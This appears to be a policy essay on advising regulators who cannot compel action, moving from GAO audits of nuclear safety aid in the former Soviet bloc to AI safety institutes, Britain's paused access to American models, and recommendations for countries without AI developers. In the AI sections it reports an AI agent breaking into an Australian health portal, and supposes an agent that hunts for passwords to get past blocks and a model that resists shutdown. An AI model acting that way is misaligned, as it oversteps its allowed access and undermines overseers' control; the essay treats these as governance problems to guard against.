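
### Handing over in Ukraine

Leaving well also requires a plan for who will do the work next. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this in *Ukraine* (2025), a review of American help with Ukraine's nuclear safety and security. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, an extra $161.3 million for this and related work.

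The NNSA had already handed over some tasks. It trained and equipped 19 Ukrainian teams to collect forensic evidence after a nuclear incident, and taught Ukrainians to train others. By the NNSA's account, Ukraine was expanding this group without direct American help. The agency also gave a Ukrainian partner the materials for a course on protecting civilians in a radiation emergency, and the partner took over teaching it.

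Other work had no formal transition plan. The NNSA expected to hand over its radiation monitors at border crossings in 2028. It expected to hand over the protection of sites with radioactive material, and a network of remote radiation sensors, once the war ended or the security situation stabilised.

The agency did have good ways to judge whether Ukraine was ready. Its radiological security office used 47 yes-or-no questions about the country and 38 about each site, including whether inspectors had the authority to enter sites, make unannounced visits and enforce compliance, and whether a site was paying for things that the Americans used to pay for. From the answers, the agency could identify a powerless inspectorate or an unfunded site, which it could not do by counting trained guards. The programme against nuclear smuggling used only five questions, which covered procedures, operation,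 training, maintenance and evaluation, but not who would pay once American money stopped.

However, the NNSA had not documented how its programmes would use the answers. No plan set out who would seek a change in the law, and by what date, if inspectors lacked the authority to enforce the rules, or whether the Americans would delay their departure if the law stayed the same. Without such a plan, a provider can correctly find that a counterpart lacks the power to do a job and still leave the counterpart responsible for it.

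NNSA officials had understandable reasons for the delay. They did not know how long the war would last or what Ukraine could afford afterwards. Under martial law they were also working with different Ukrainian agencies from those that would be responsible in peacetime, so they might train people who would later have no authority over the work. GAO accepted that the timing was uncertain but thought NNSA could write plans and adapt them as conditions changed. The Department of Energy agreed and promised to formalise plans, as appropriate, by 30 September 2025.

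The uncertainty seems to strengthen the case for a plan. The NNSA could list the wartime and peacetime agency for each task and invite staff from both to the training. At the dam, a plan might name the two engineers who will take over the flood calculations, the law that lets them enter the site, and the budget that will pay for new gauges. The inspectorate would have to get the finance ministry to sign that budget a year before the adviser leaves. If the ministry refuses, the provider still has a year to find other money, choose cheaper gauges, or tell the people downstream that nobody will be monitoring the dam.

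## A full case: advising nuclear regulators who could not close reactors

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and contaminated more than 60,000 square miles of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up five years later, several poor new states inherited reactors with similar faults. In July 1992 the G-7, a group of large industrial democracies, agreed on a plan to make these reactors safer and get the worst closed as soon as practicable.

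GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994), the first of three audits of this effort, counted 58 Soviet-designed reactors in the former Soviet Union and in central and eastern Europe. Western experts thought 25 fell far below international standards and would cost too much to upgrade. Fifteen were RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and ten were VVER 440/230s, an early water-cooled model. Neither type had a containment structure, the steel-lined concrete dome that keeps radioactive material inside after a severe accident.

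Most of the reactors were in countries without a nuclear safety law or an effective regulator. In Ukraine, the regulator's staff earned $40 to $80 a month, less than the plant operators they inspected. Russia's regulator, Gosatomnadzor, could order a reactor closed only if it showed that an accident was imminent or very likely. But a badly designed reactor can be too dangerous to run for another 20 years even if an accident is unlikely on any given day. Gosatomnadzor therefore had little power over the risk that most worried western governments.

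### Who helped whom

The US government divided its share of the work between two agencies. The Department of Energy helped the plants by training operators, writing emergency instructions and supplying simulators and fire equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, helped the regulators. The European Union, the largest donor, had its own programmes, and the EBRD managed a joint fund.

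The NRC's chairman hoped that foreign regulators would eventually have the kind of authority the NRC has in the United States. The chairman told GAO that closing unsafe plants would "ultimately depend upon the strength and independence of such regulators", and that early closures would be an important measure of whether American help had strengthened Russia's regulator.

Most of the money went to the plants, whose operators wanted to keep the reactors running. By September 1999, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000), the Department of Energy had spent $324 million helping the plants, ten times the $32.5 million the NRC had spent helping the regulators who were supposed to restrain them. Among all donors, about 14 per cent of contributions went towards strengthening regulators. There was a good reason to start with the plants, since equipment such as a metal fire door improves safety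 without a new law.

The NRC had little control over its budget for this work. Nearly all its money came from fees on American nuclear companies, which generally opposed spending it abroad, so the NRC relied on other agencies for funds. *Funding for Nuclear Regulatory Commission Material Protection, Control, and Accounting Assistance* (Callan, 1998) describes a related NRC programme on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, which had two staff posts and, a month before the new financial year, no assured funding. The NRC also had to return $506,000 meant for Ukraine because it had not committed the money within two years. Its officials gave GAO conflicting explanations.

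### What the regulators could do with the help

The NRC taught foreign regulators how to inspect and license plants, partly by having them work alongside its own staff. In the programme Callan describes, Russian inspectors watched an NRC team test the Braidwood plant's defences against sabotage, and NRC staff joined the Russian inspectors on an inspection of the Leningrad plant. The inspectors could use what they learned on their next plant visit, but they could not make the plant fix the problems they found.

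Changing that required legislation. In 1994 the NRC commented on a draft Russian nuclear law, mainly to make Gosatomnadzor's independence clearer, and President Boris Yeltsin signed the law in November 1995. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) reports that both agencies saw the law as a significant step. But Gosatomnadzor's first deputy chairman said that its fines were worth little, and that it could not function within Russia's nuclear bureaucracy without proper legal backing. A further law on the regulator's own role still had to be written.

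The NRC also provided simulators that showed regulators, on ordinary computer screens, how a plant behaves. Ukraine's regulator had some by October 1999, and had opened an emergency centre the year before. A similar centre in Moscow took longer, partly because Russian customs officers impounded three antennas, and then ten modems that Gosatomnadzor's own officials had carried into the country. These seizures suggest that Gosatomnadzor had little influence over other parts of the government and was unlikely to win a dispute with the atomic energy ministry.

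The most ambitious technical project was a probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor at the Kalinin plant in Russia. Such an assessment identifies the ways a serious accident could begin, estimates how likely each safety system is to fail, and combines the results into an expected frequency of accidents. Gosatomnadzor was to coordinate six Russian organisations, including the plant's designer and operator. The NRC hoped the work would raise Gosatomnadzor's standing as well as its skill. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the NRC was trying to give the regulator more real authority by making it better informed.

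By 1999 nearly all Soviet-designed plants had some form of risk assessment, and their owners increasingly cited the results as proof that the plants were now safe. At a conference that year, Lithuanian officials used accident frequencies to show improvements at one of their RBMKs. Several American experts told GAO that this was misleading, because the figure depends heavily on the quality of the data and on how thoroughly outsiders have checked it.

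Lithuania's experience also suggests that giving a regulator the power to close a reactor may not be enough. In 1994 the government accepted a $38 million grant from the EBRD's fund and agreed to stop one of its two RBMKs by mid-1998 unless its safety authority issued a new licence, which it did. The decision may have been technically sound, since the grant had paid for safety improvements. But the plant produced 83 per cent of the country's electricity in 1997, and few regulators would find it easy to shut down half of such a plant.

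A senior official at Gosatomnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, told GAO that RBMK reactors were inherently unsafe and should close. All eleven of Russia's RBMKs kept running. The official needed no further persuading from western advisers but could not close a reactor, just as the inspector in the earlier example could not lower the reservoir.

### Results by country

The programme started slowly. By May 1994 donors had pledged about $785 million but had completed projects worth only $57 million, or 7 per cent. Many western contractors refused to work on the reactors without protection from lawsuits if there was an accident. Host officials complained that they were getting too many studies and too little equipment. Equipment could also be held up after it arrived. Russian customs impounded 100 fire suits meant for the Smolensk plant, and a court gave them to a local fire company, which could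 not use them and sent them on to the plant about a year late.

By 2000 donors had contributed about $1.9 billion. These figures from GAO show where most of it went:

| Country | Reactors | Highest-risk reactors | Safety aid ($ million) | Aid per reactor ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 24 | 15 | 734 | 31 |
| Ukraine | 14 | 1 | 629 | 45 |
| Bulgaria | 6 | 4 | 132 | 22 |
| Lithuania | 2 | 2 | 123 | 62 |
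| Slovakia | 4 | 2 | 56 | 14 |
| Czech Republic | 4 | 0 | 50 | 13 |
| Hungary | 4 | 0 | 42 | 11 |
| Armenia | 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

Experts from 32 countries and international organisations met in Vienna in June 1999 to review the decade's work. They concluded that plants were better run and regulators more independent and competent, but that regulators still needed more money and enforcement powers. According to American officials there, only Hungary, the Czech Republic and, to some extent, Slovakia had made real progress in adopting western safety practices. Ukraine could not afford to meet its own goals, and Russia was behind everyone else.

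The three countries that made the most progress received the least aid per reactor. This suggests that a host's finances and its interest in changing mattered more than the amount of help. It does not mean that the aid was useless, because donors deliberately sent more to countries with worse reactors, and Hungary and the Czech Republic had only newer models.

These judgements rely mostly on expert opinion. The plants had only recently begun to record standard safety data, so nobody could compare accident risks before and after the help. The Department of Energy reported instead that it had trained more than 6,000 operators.

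In one encouraging case, staff at the Khmelnytskyy plant in Ukraine said that practice on an American simulator had enabled them to deal with a real incident without shutting the reactor down. They estimated that a shutdown would have cost $600,000 in lost electricity sales. The training apparently made the plant both safer and more profitable, so its managers had good reason to welcome the help, but it did not give them an incentive to close the plant.

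The programme had made the least progress on its goal of closing reactors. By October 1996 none of the highest-risk reactors had closed, and Armenia had restarted one that had been idle since 1988. Ukraine closed one at Chernobyl later that year because it could not afford to replace worn-out parts. The remaining 25 were still running in 2000.

### Safety help that prolongs the danger

GAO warned in 1994 that safety help might encourage countries that had not committed to closing the reactors to keep them running. In 1996 it criticised an $8.5 million project to improve maintenance at RBMK plants. The Department of Energy replied that its equipment corrected specific safety problems and did not extend a reactor's life. GAO answered that repairing any part a plant relies on helps keep the plant in service.

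By 1999, experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the International Atomic Energy Agency had told GAO that the help had encouraged the reactors' continued operation. In May that year, Russia's economy minister wrote to thank donors for helping Russia modernise its nuclear plants, including those the donors wanted closed. A State Department official said donors had recognised only after the programme began that their help might keep reactors running, but still thought it right to protect people from an accident in the meantime.

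A calculation with invented figures shows how long an extension would cancel out the benefit. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident each year and would otherwise run for 10 more years. The total risk is about 1 per cent. If safety help halves the yearly risk but leads the owner to run the reactor for 20 years, the total risk is still about 1 per cent. More generally, if the reactor has T years left and the help cuts the yearly risk by a share c, the benefit disappears when the extension reaches:

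T × c ÷ (1 − c)

If a reactor has 10 years left and the advice cuts its annual risk by 20 per cent, running it for only 2.5 more years cancels the benefit. A small improvement can therefore do more harm than good if it keeps a reactor running even a few years longer. The calculation leaves out the value of the extra electricity and the harm from whatever would replace it, such as pollution from coal.

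The extension of the reactors' operating lives matters only if the help caused it, and in Russia it probably did not. By 1994, when donors had delivered very little, Russian officials were already calling the closure of their RBMKs "pure fantasy". The minister's letter shows that Russia found the help useful for defending its policy, but it does not show that Russia would have closed the reactors without that help. If the reactors were going to run anyway, the help made them less dangerous.

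Refusing help can also do harm. In June 1999 the Department of Energy declined to replace a steam valve at a Russian VVER 440/230 because a new one might prolong the plant's operation. If the plant kept running regardless, the refusal may only have left it with a worse valve. The case for refusing is stronger when an owner is seriously considering closure and the repair could persuade them to keep the plant open.

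### Closing reactors to join the European Union

The first attempts to attach conditions to the aid had failed. In 1993 Bulgaria agreed that, in return for a $28 million equipment grant from the EBRD's fund, it would close its four VVER 440/230s in stages by 1998 if it had enough replacement power. It did not find the power, and all four kept running. Like Lithuania's agreement, Bulgaria's included a condition that let the government keep its reactors open without breaching the agreement.

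The grants were also tiny compared with the cost of closing the reactors. A 1993 study by the World Bank and other institutions estimated that replacing the highest-risk reactors would cost about $21 billion, or roughly $800 million each. Bulgaria's grant came to $7 million a reactor. An EBRD official told GAO that such grants were too small to determine whether a country closed its reactors.

The European Union had much more to offer. Countries that wanted to join had to commit to closing, by agreed dates, any reactor that they could not bring up to international standards at a reasonable cost. In November 1999 Slovakia accepted closure dates of 2006 and 2008, although nobody had yet linked any money to them. Bulgaria and Lithuania also made commitments. European Court of Auditors' *EU Financial Assistance for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Plants* (2011) records when the eight reactors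 closed:

| Reactor | Began commercial operation | End of design life | Closed | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1, Bulgaria | 1974 | 2004 | 2002 | 2 |
| Kozloduy 2, Bulgaria | 1975 | 2005 | 2002 | 3 |
| Kozloduy 3, Bulgaria | 1981 | 2011 | 2006 | 5 |
| Kozloduy 4, Bulgaria | 1982 | 2011 | 2006 | 5 |
| Ignalina 1, Lithuania | 1984 | 2013 | 2004 | 9 |
| Ignalina 2, Lithuania | 1987 | 2017 | 2009 | 8 |
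| Bohunice 1, Slovakia | 1980 | 2008 | 2006 | 2 |
| Bohunice 2, Slovakia | 1981 | 2010 | 2008 | 2 |

Slovakia met both of its closure dates, and Bulgaria closed its first two reactors sooner than American officials had expected in 2000. Lithuania and Slovakia closed all four of theirs after they had already received the main reward, EU membership, in May 2004. By then their accession treaties required the closures, so keeping the reactors open would have broken EU law.

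The eight reactors closed a combined 36 years before the end of their design lives, an average of four and a half years each. That probably understates the effect, because owners often extend a reactor's life. Russia ran the oldest RBMK at its Leningrad plant from 1974 until December 2018. If the eight would otherwise have run as long, closing them prevented a combined total of about 150 years of operation.

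The EU promised €2.85 billion up to 2013 to help the three countries dismantle the reactors and cope with the loss of electricity. This was far more than the earlier grants, but the European Court of Auditors still found a shortfall of about €2.5 billion. In 2016 the Court estimated that dismantling would cost at least €5.7 billion, and Agence Europe's *Worrying financing delays and deficits in projects to dismantle nuclear power stations* reports the Court's warning that the cost could reach €11.4 billion.

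The countries met the closure dates the EU had set but fell behind on dismantling the reactors. The EU had provided the dismantling money as a general allocation, without fully assessing needs or setting specific results to achieve. The European Court of Auditors (2016) concluded that this funding had not created the right incentives to finish the work on time and at a reasonable cost.

### How much the conditions explain

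By the end of 2009, all eight of the highest-risk reactors in countries joining the EU had closed, but none of Russia's 15 had. Russia's agreements with the EBRD required safety analyses and operating permits but set no general closure dates, and by 1998 the bank had found that Gosatomnadzor did not feel bound by the agreements. Armenia had agreed to close its reactor by 2004 but was still running it twenty years later.

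Dependence on nuclear power does not explain this pattern. Lithuania gave up its main source of power and Russia did not, even though closure should have been easier for Russia. In 1997 nuclear power supplied 83 per cent of Lithuania's electricity and only 14 per cent of Russia's. The Lithuanian figure somewhat exaggerates the country's needs, because Lithuania also exported nuclear electricity.

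Politics explains more. Russia had designed the reactors, rejected the western view that they needed to close promptly, and planned to expand nuclear power. It was not applying to join the EU, so the EU could not offer it the same bargain. The comparison therefore shows that a very large reward can change the decision of a government that wants it, but not that tougher conditions on safety aid would have worked with Russia.

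EU membership also made closure easier to afford. It brought compensation, investment and access to a larger market, so part of its effect may have come from these benefits rather than from the condition itself. And four of the eight reactors closed only two or three years before their design lives ended. The strongest evidence comes from Ignalina, where Lithuania gave up 17 years of operation from two reactors it badly needed.

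Chernobyl shows that rewards other than EU membership could work. In 1995 Ukraine promised the G-7 that it would close the plant by 2000, in an agreement that anticipated about $2.3 billion in loans and grants. As late as October 1999 the plant's director opposed closure, 6,000 jobs were at risk, and a deputy energy minister was threatening to advise against closure unless more money came. Ukraine still closed the last reactor in December 2000. But only one of the original four was running by then, and the plant's notoriety put unusual pressure on both sides to reach a deal.

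Technical advice still contributed to the closures. The EU based its demand on a 1993 study by the European Commission, which found that RBMKs and VVER 440/230s were not safe enough and that upgrades could not make them so. Without that finding, applicants could more easily have dismissed the demand as arbitrary. The same finding had been available to Gosatomnadzor for years, but the regulator had no reward to offer the Russian government for acting on it.

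## AI safety help for governments that cannot compel developers

Russia's nuclear regulator could at least inspect the reactors its officials wanted to close. Most governments worried about advanced AI cannot inspect the most capable models, because the companies that build them (frontier developers) are mostly in the United States and China. Many of these governments have set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises ministers. But an institute usually needs a foreign company's permission to test a model before release, and it cannot make the company change the model or delay the release.

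In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government health data portal and gained access to files. An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Australian officials disclosed the breach on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Australia can make the portal more secure, but it depends on OpenAI to change how the agent behaves.

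### Which powers these governments have

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including France, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Peru. None hosts a frontier developer, which the study defines by how much computing power a company has used to train a model. The researchers looked for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and left out defence and national security.

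The jurisdictions reviewed had 382 provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 85 of these, or 22 per cent, were binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of the 85. About half of the jurisdictions had no binding rule of their own.

Governments have written many rules about testing but made few of them compulsory. In one study of 136 provisions on testing and checking models, six were binding, and only two of those placed a duty on the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI law. The study's abstract lists only the EU's duty, but its detailed findings include Korea's. The two laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the developer can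 argue otherwise. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two further conditions.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The AI Office can demand information from a developer, run its own tests, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Britain's 12 binding provisions are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

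These governments have much more power over organisations that buy or use AI inside their borders. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires companies selling AI to the government to test it before release and again after a major update. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. In New South Wales, government agencies must check whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance. Brazil's courts must report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours.

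Such rules work because the authority already has power over those who must obey. A bank that ignores the Emirati central bank's rule risks losing its licence, even though the rule is officially only guidance. A Japanese interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Counting only binding laws therefore understates what some governments can do. However, the study mostly records what documents require and cannot show how often anyone complies.

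The limits on existing regulators' powers were also designed for other problems. A bank may have to report a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment. If a model at the bank tried to avoid being shut down but caused none of these, the bank might not have to report it. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no rule of their own requiring anyone to report serious AI incidents. Across the whole sample, only three provisions set both a reporting deadline and a penalty for missing it.

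Researchers disagree about whether governments without a frontier developer should try to influence how companies build models. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that these governments should concentrate on how people use AI, because they cannot bind the United States and even the EU has struggled to enforce its law. They also cite two opposing views of the EU's reach. Christoph expects developers to sell the same model everywhere and merely give European customers more paperwork. Iradukunda argues that the EU's code of practice for developers calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be expensive.

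Some EU requirements may change what companies do in other countries, while others may not. A company can easily write a risk report for Europe alone, but if it retrains a model to refuse help with weapons, it has little reason to keep selling the old version in Kenya. A country that cannot compel developers would therefore gain more from an EU rule that changes the model than from one that requires another document. It would still need its own rules for hospitals and banks, which could use even a safer model carelessly.

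### What the institutes have agreed and delivered

Britain opened its AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help. Many of them work together through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

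Some of this help has clearly reached its recipients. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the British institute's free program for testing AI models. The network's members used Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean program, in a joint pilot test, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024.

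Software is well suited to a counterpart with little power. A scientist in another institute can install a testing tool such as Inspect without a new law or a minister's signature, and can keep using it after the adviser leaves. But the institute still needs a model to test, and someone else has to act on the result.

Britain's recent agreements with Australia and Canada cover more than software. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced a memorandum that ministers signed in Canberra in May 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) followed on 13 October.

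| Arrangement | What the parties agreed | What they had delivered |
|---|---|---|
| International network | To develop shared methods for testing AI | A joint pilot test |
| Inspect | No agreement needed | Software that several institutes use |
| UK and Australia, May 2026 | To share information and research, and to allow for staff exchanges | A signed memorandum, at the time of the announcement |
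| UK and Canada, October 2026 | To share information, work on common standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests | A renewal of their 2024 partnership, at the time of the announcement |

Britain and Canada first announced their partnership in May 2024, and almost two and a half years later they were still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Some may have taken place informally, and institutes can exchange useful information without moving staff. But a provider judging the agreement in a year's time should ask how many people have moved, what tests the two institutes have run together and whether either government has changed anything as a result.

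An exchange would teach an Australian scientist how Britain tests frontier models, but the scientist might have no unreleased model to test at home. Britain could share its results instead, but its access to models depends on the trust of American companies, which may object if it tells a third country about their models' weaknesses. The agreement with Canada allows sensitive reports to go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. That could help with secrecy, though countries outside the partnership would gain nothing from it.

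A further problem in poorer countries is that the body that should use the advice may not exist yet. Kenya belongs to the international network. In its national strategy, the government promised a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Schwab and colleagues found that it had not set one up. A Kenyan bill would create a system for accrediting auditors and an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, but it was still in committee in mid-2026. Nigeria had a similar bill pending, and South Africa had withdrawn its draft AI policy that April.

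Foreign institutes offer help with testing because it is what they know best. A Kenyan institute modelled on Britain's could run excellent tests and still have no say over the models. That would be an expensive form of isomorphic mimicry, in which an institution copies another's form without gaining its function. Kenya might get more from a week's help with the bill's enforcement clauses, or from an adviser at its central bank, which already supervises companies that use AI.

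The better-resourced partner also tends to choose the subjects and methods, which Schwab and colleagues cite as a risk of partnerships like Kenya's. In a related case, none of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the first binding treaty on AI with the Council of Europe were African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the council's AI committee as observers only in 2025, after the council had adopted the text. A poorer country that helps design tests can ask for ones that matter locally, such as whether a model gives safe medical advice in Swahili.

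### Britain's interrupted access to American models

Britain has no major AI developer, but its institute is the world's best-funded government AI body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Under voluntary agreements, American companies routinely let the institute's scientists test new models before release. The companies benefit because the scientists have found dozens of weaknesses.

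In September 2026 this stopped for at least one model. Anthropic, an American developer, made Claude Mythos 5.1 available only to certain American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he also noted the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

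On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

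There was a reasonable case for the American position. A model that can find weaknesses in computer systems is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a few weeks' notice would let American agencies fix some of the weaknesses in their own systems. But Britain had built its AI safety policy around early access. That week its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations proposing a leading role for the institute. President Donald Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

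The companies had to choose between disappointing the institute and angering their own government, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, an account of the Politico story on the Greek news site enikos.gr. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1 in the US and abroad as soon as possible.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute already lacked Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so its scientists waited longer than 17 days for at least one model. However, ministers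 never confirmed a wider loss of access, and the institute had not lost all access.

It is also unclear which models the institute received. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name all the models. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not show that the institute received Mythos 5.1.

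The institute's counterparts were researchers and managers at the companies. They may have wanted to share the models as much as ever, but the decision had moved to an office in Washington that had no obligation to the institute. The dam inspector had the same problem with the energy minister. Three years of good technical work had made the institute useful to developers but had given it no right that the White House had to respect.

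Goodwill still mattered. Narayan credited conversations between the two governments for the renewed testing, and the institute's reputation presumably helped Britain make its case. Narayan also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any outcome will last.

Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that compelling companies to share them would require legislation. But a British law could not easily make an American company hand over an unreleased model that its own government had told it to keep. Britain could more plausibly ban untested models in places such as hospitals and power stations. Developers would then lose sales by withholding a model. The ban would need exceptions, because British organisations might otherwise have to wait for a tool that would help them find weaknesses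 before an attacker did.

A less drastic safeguard would be an agreement about what happens when access stops. The United States could promise notice, a deadline for its review and a named official to hear complaints. If it withheld a model, American testers could run Britain's tests on their own copy and send back the results. Some American evaluators already use Inspect, which would make this easier. The British scientists would have to trust tests they had not run themselves, but that would be better than having no results.

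### Safety help between rivals

Governments sometimes have reason to share safety advice even with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), explain that both sides could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war. The early devices were also simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing secrets about their weapons.

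A Soviet weapons scientist who recommended such a lock would have had a good argument to give the leadership, because the lock would tighten its control over its own officers. The reforms that American advisers wanted in Iraq, by contrast, would have weakened al-Maliki's control. Even with that argument, only the Soviet government could have ordered its forces to fit the locks, and receiving a design did not oblige it to.

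More complicated devices would be harder to share. Engineers would have to discuss how a lock fits into a particular warhead, test it and correct mistakes, so a drawing or a lecture would not be enough. They would need to trust each other, and both governments would have to trust them not to reveal too much. The rival's engineers might also suspect that the device contained a hidden way to disable their weapons.

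Bucknall and colleagues considered which kinds of AI safety research rivals such as the United States and China could share. They asked whether working together would make AI more powerful in general, help one rival to catch up, expose secrets or give either side a chance to do harm. The last column of this table adds to their assessment by listing who would have to use the work.

| Area | Example | Main danger in sharing it | Who has to put it to use |
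|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security | Both governments and the data centres' owners |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state could push for standards that favour its own companies | Regulators or company executives |
| Infrastructure | Test software, or a shared computing centre | A rival could use it to build stronger models, or tamper with it | Scientists for software, governments for a computing centre |
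| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | The tests could reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Scientists for the tests, developers for any changes |

They judged that it would be easier to cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification usually confirms something a company has already claimed, so it need not improve anyone's model. Inspectors could also agree in advance on what to measure. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors whose resolution was kept within a set limit.

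Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are more sensitive because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and a rival could use what they discover to improve its own models. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Tests of whether a model gives biased answers would reveal much less.

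Bucknall and colleagues reasoned carefully about the risks but did not measure them or try to compare the benefits. They stress that the harder areas may still be worth attempting. For example, sharing test software such as Inspect probably exposes little sensitive information, even though infrastructure as a whole ranks as difficult.

The safest subjects for scientists to share are often those they have the least power to put into practice. Laboratories in two countries could invent a reliable way to check a data centre's computing use, but admitting foreign inspectors would take an agreement between governments, and probably pressure on the company as well. The scientists could, however, start using the same test software immediately.

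Protocols differ in how senior the people approving them must be. A regulator's staff might adopt a common definition of an incident without involving a president, but a promise to stop training a dangerous model needs approval from a company's senior executives. In China, a research academy under the industry ministry published a set of safety commitments that 17 companies signed in the first round. The academy probably found it easier to get signatures than an independent university would have, because companies know the ministry is behind it.

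American and Chinese scientists have plenty of contact, and China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. By April 2025, when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, the two governments had held only one dedicated meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scientists may have helped to make that agreement possible, but only the presidents could commit to it.

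Scientists can finish some joint work without such permission. Experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an international report on AI safety in 2024. The report gave American and Chinese officials the same account of the evidence, which could make later talks easier, but no government had to act on it.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods for checking nuclear tests together in the Joint Verification Experiment. This helped negotiators make progress on arms control. The scientists' work was valuable because both governments were already considering an agreement. AI researchers could prepare verification methods now, so that the methods are ready if leaders want them.

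Evaluations look even less promising as a subject for joint work than they did in 2025. The White House kept new models from Britain, a close ally, so it is unlikely to let Chinese scientists help test them for dangerous abilities. Scientists who want results soon should probably start with published methods and models that anyone can download.

### Ten recommendations to a country without a developer

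In a hypothetical example, a large country's AI safety institute sends an adviser to a country of ten million people. The smaller country's ministries, hospitals and banks have begun to use an AI agent made by a foreign company. In tests, the agent usually behaves well, but it sometimes searches for passwords to get past whatever is blocking its task. The adviser and their counterpart, who heads a small AI unit in the digital ministry, draw up ten recommendations.

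| | Recommendation | Who can order it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy agents only from suppliers that provide test results, and ask for new ones after a major update | Procurement office | Existing control over government contracts |
| 2 | Let agents open only the files and accounts they need | Each ministry's head of IT | Staff time |
| 3 | Watch government networks for agents that go beyond their tasks | National cyber agency | Money for monitoring |
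| 4 | Practise shutting the agent off and working without it for two days | Health ministry | Hospitals' cooperation |
| 5 | Make banks report serious AI failures within 24 hours | Banking supervisor | Existing powers over banks |
| 6 | Make hospitals keep someone on duty who can stop the agent | Hospital regulator | Existing licence conditions |
| 7 | Test the next model before its release | The developer, if its government allows it | An agreement, or an ally with access |
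| 8 | Retrain the agent so that it stops looking for passwords | The developer | Pressure from a larger market |
| 9 | Delay the next model until the retraining works | The developer or its government | Pressure from a larger market or the developer's government |
| 10 | Fine developers that conceal serious incidents | Parliament | A new law, and a way to collect fines from abroad |

The country can carry out the first six itself. They cover purchasing, cyber defence, preparing for an incident and duties on organisations that use AI. The last four need a new law, an ally or the developer's consent.

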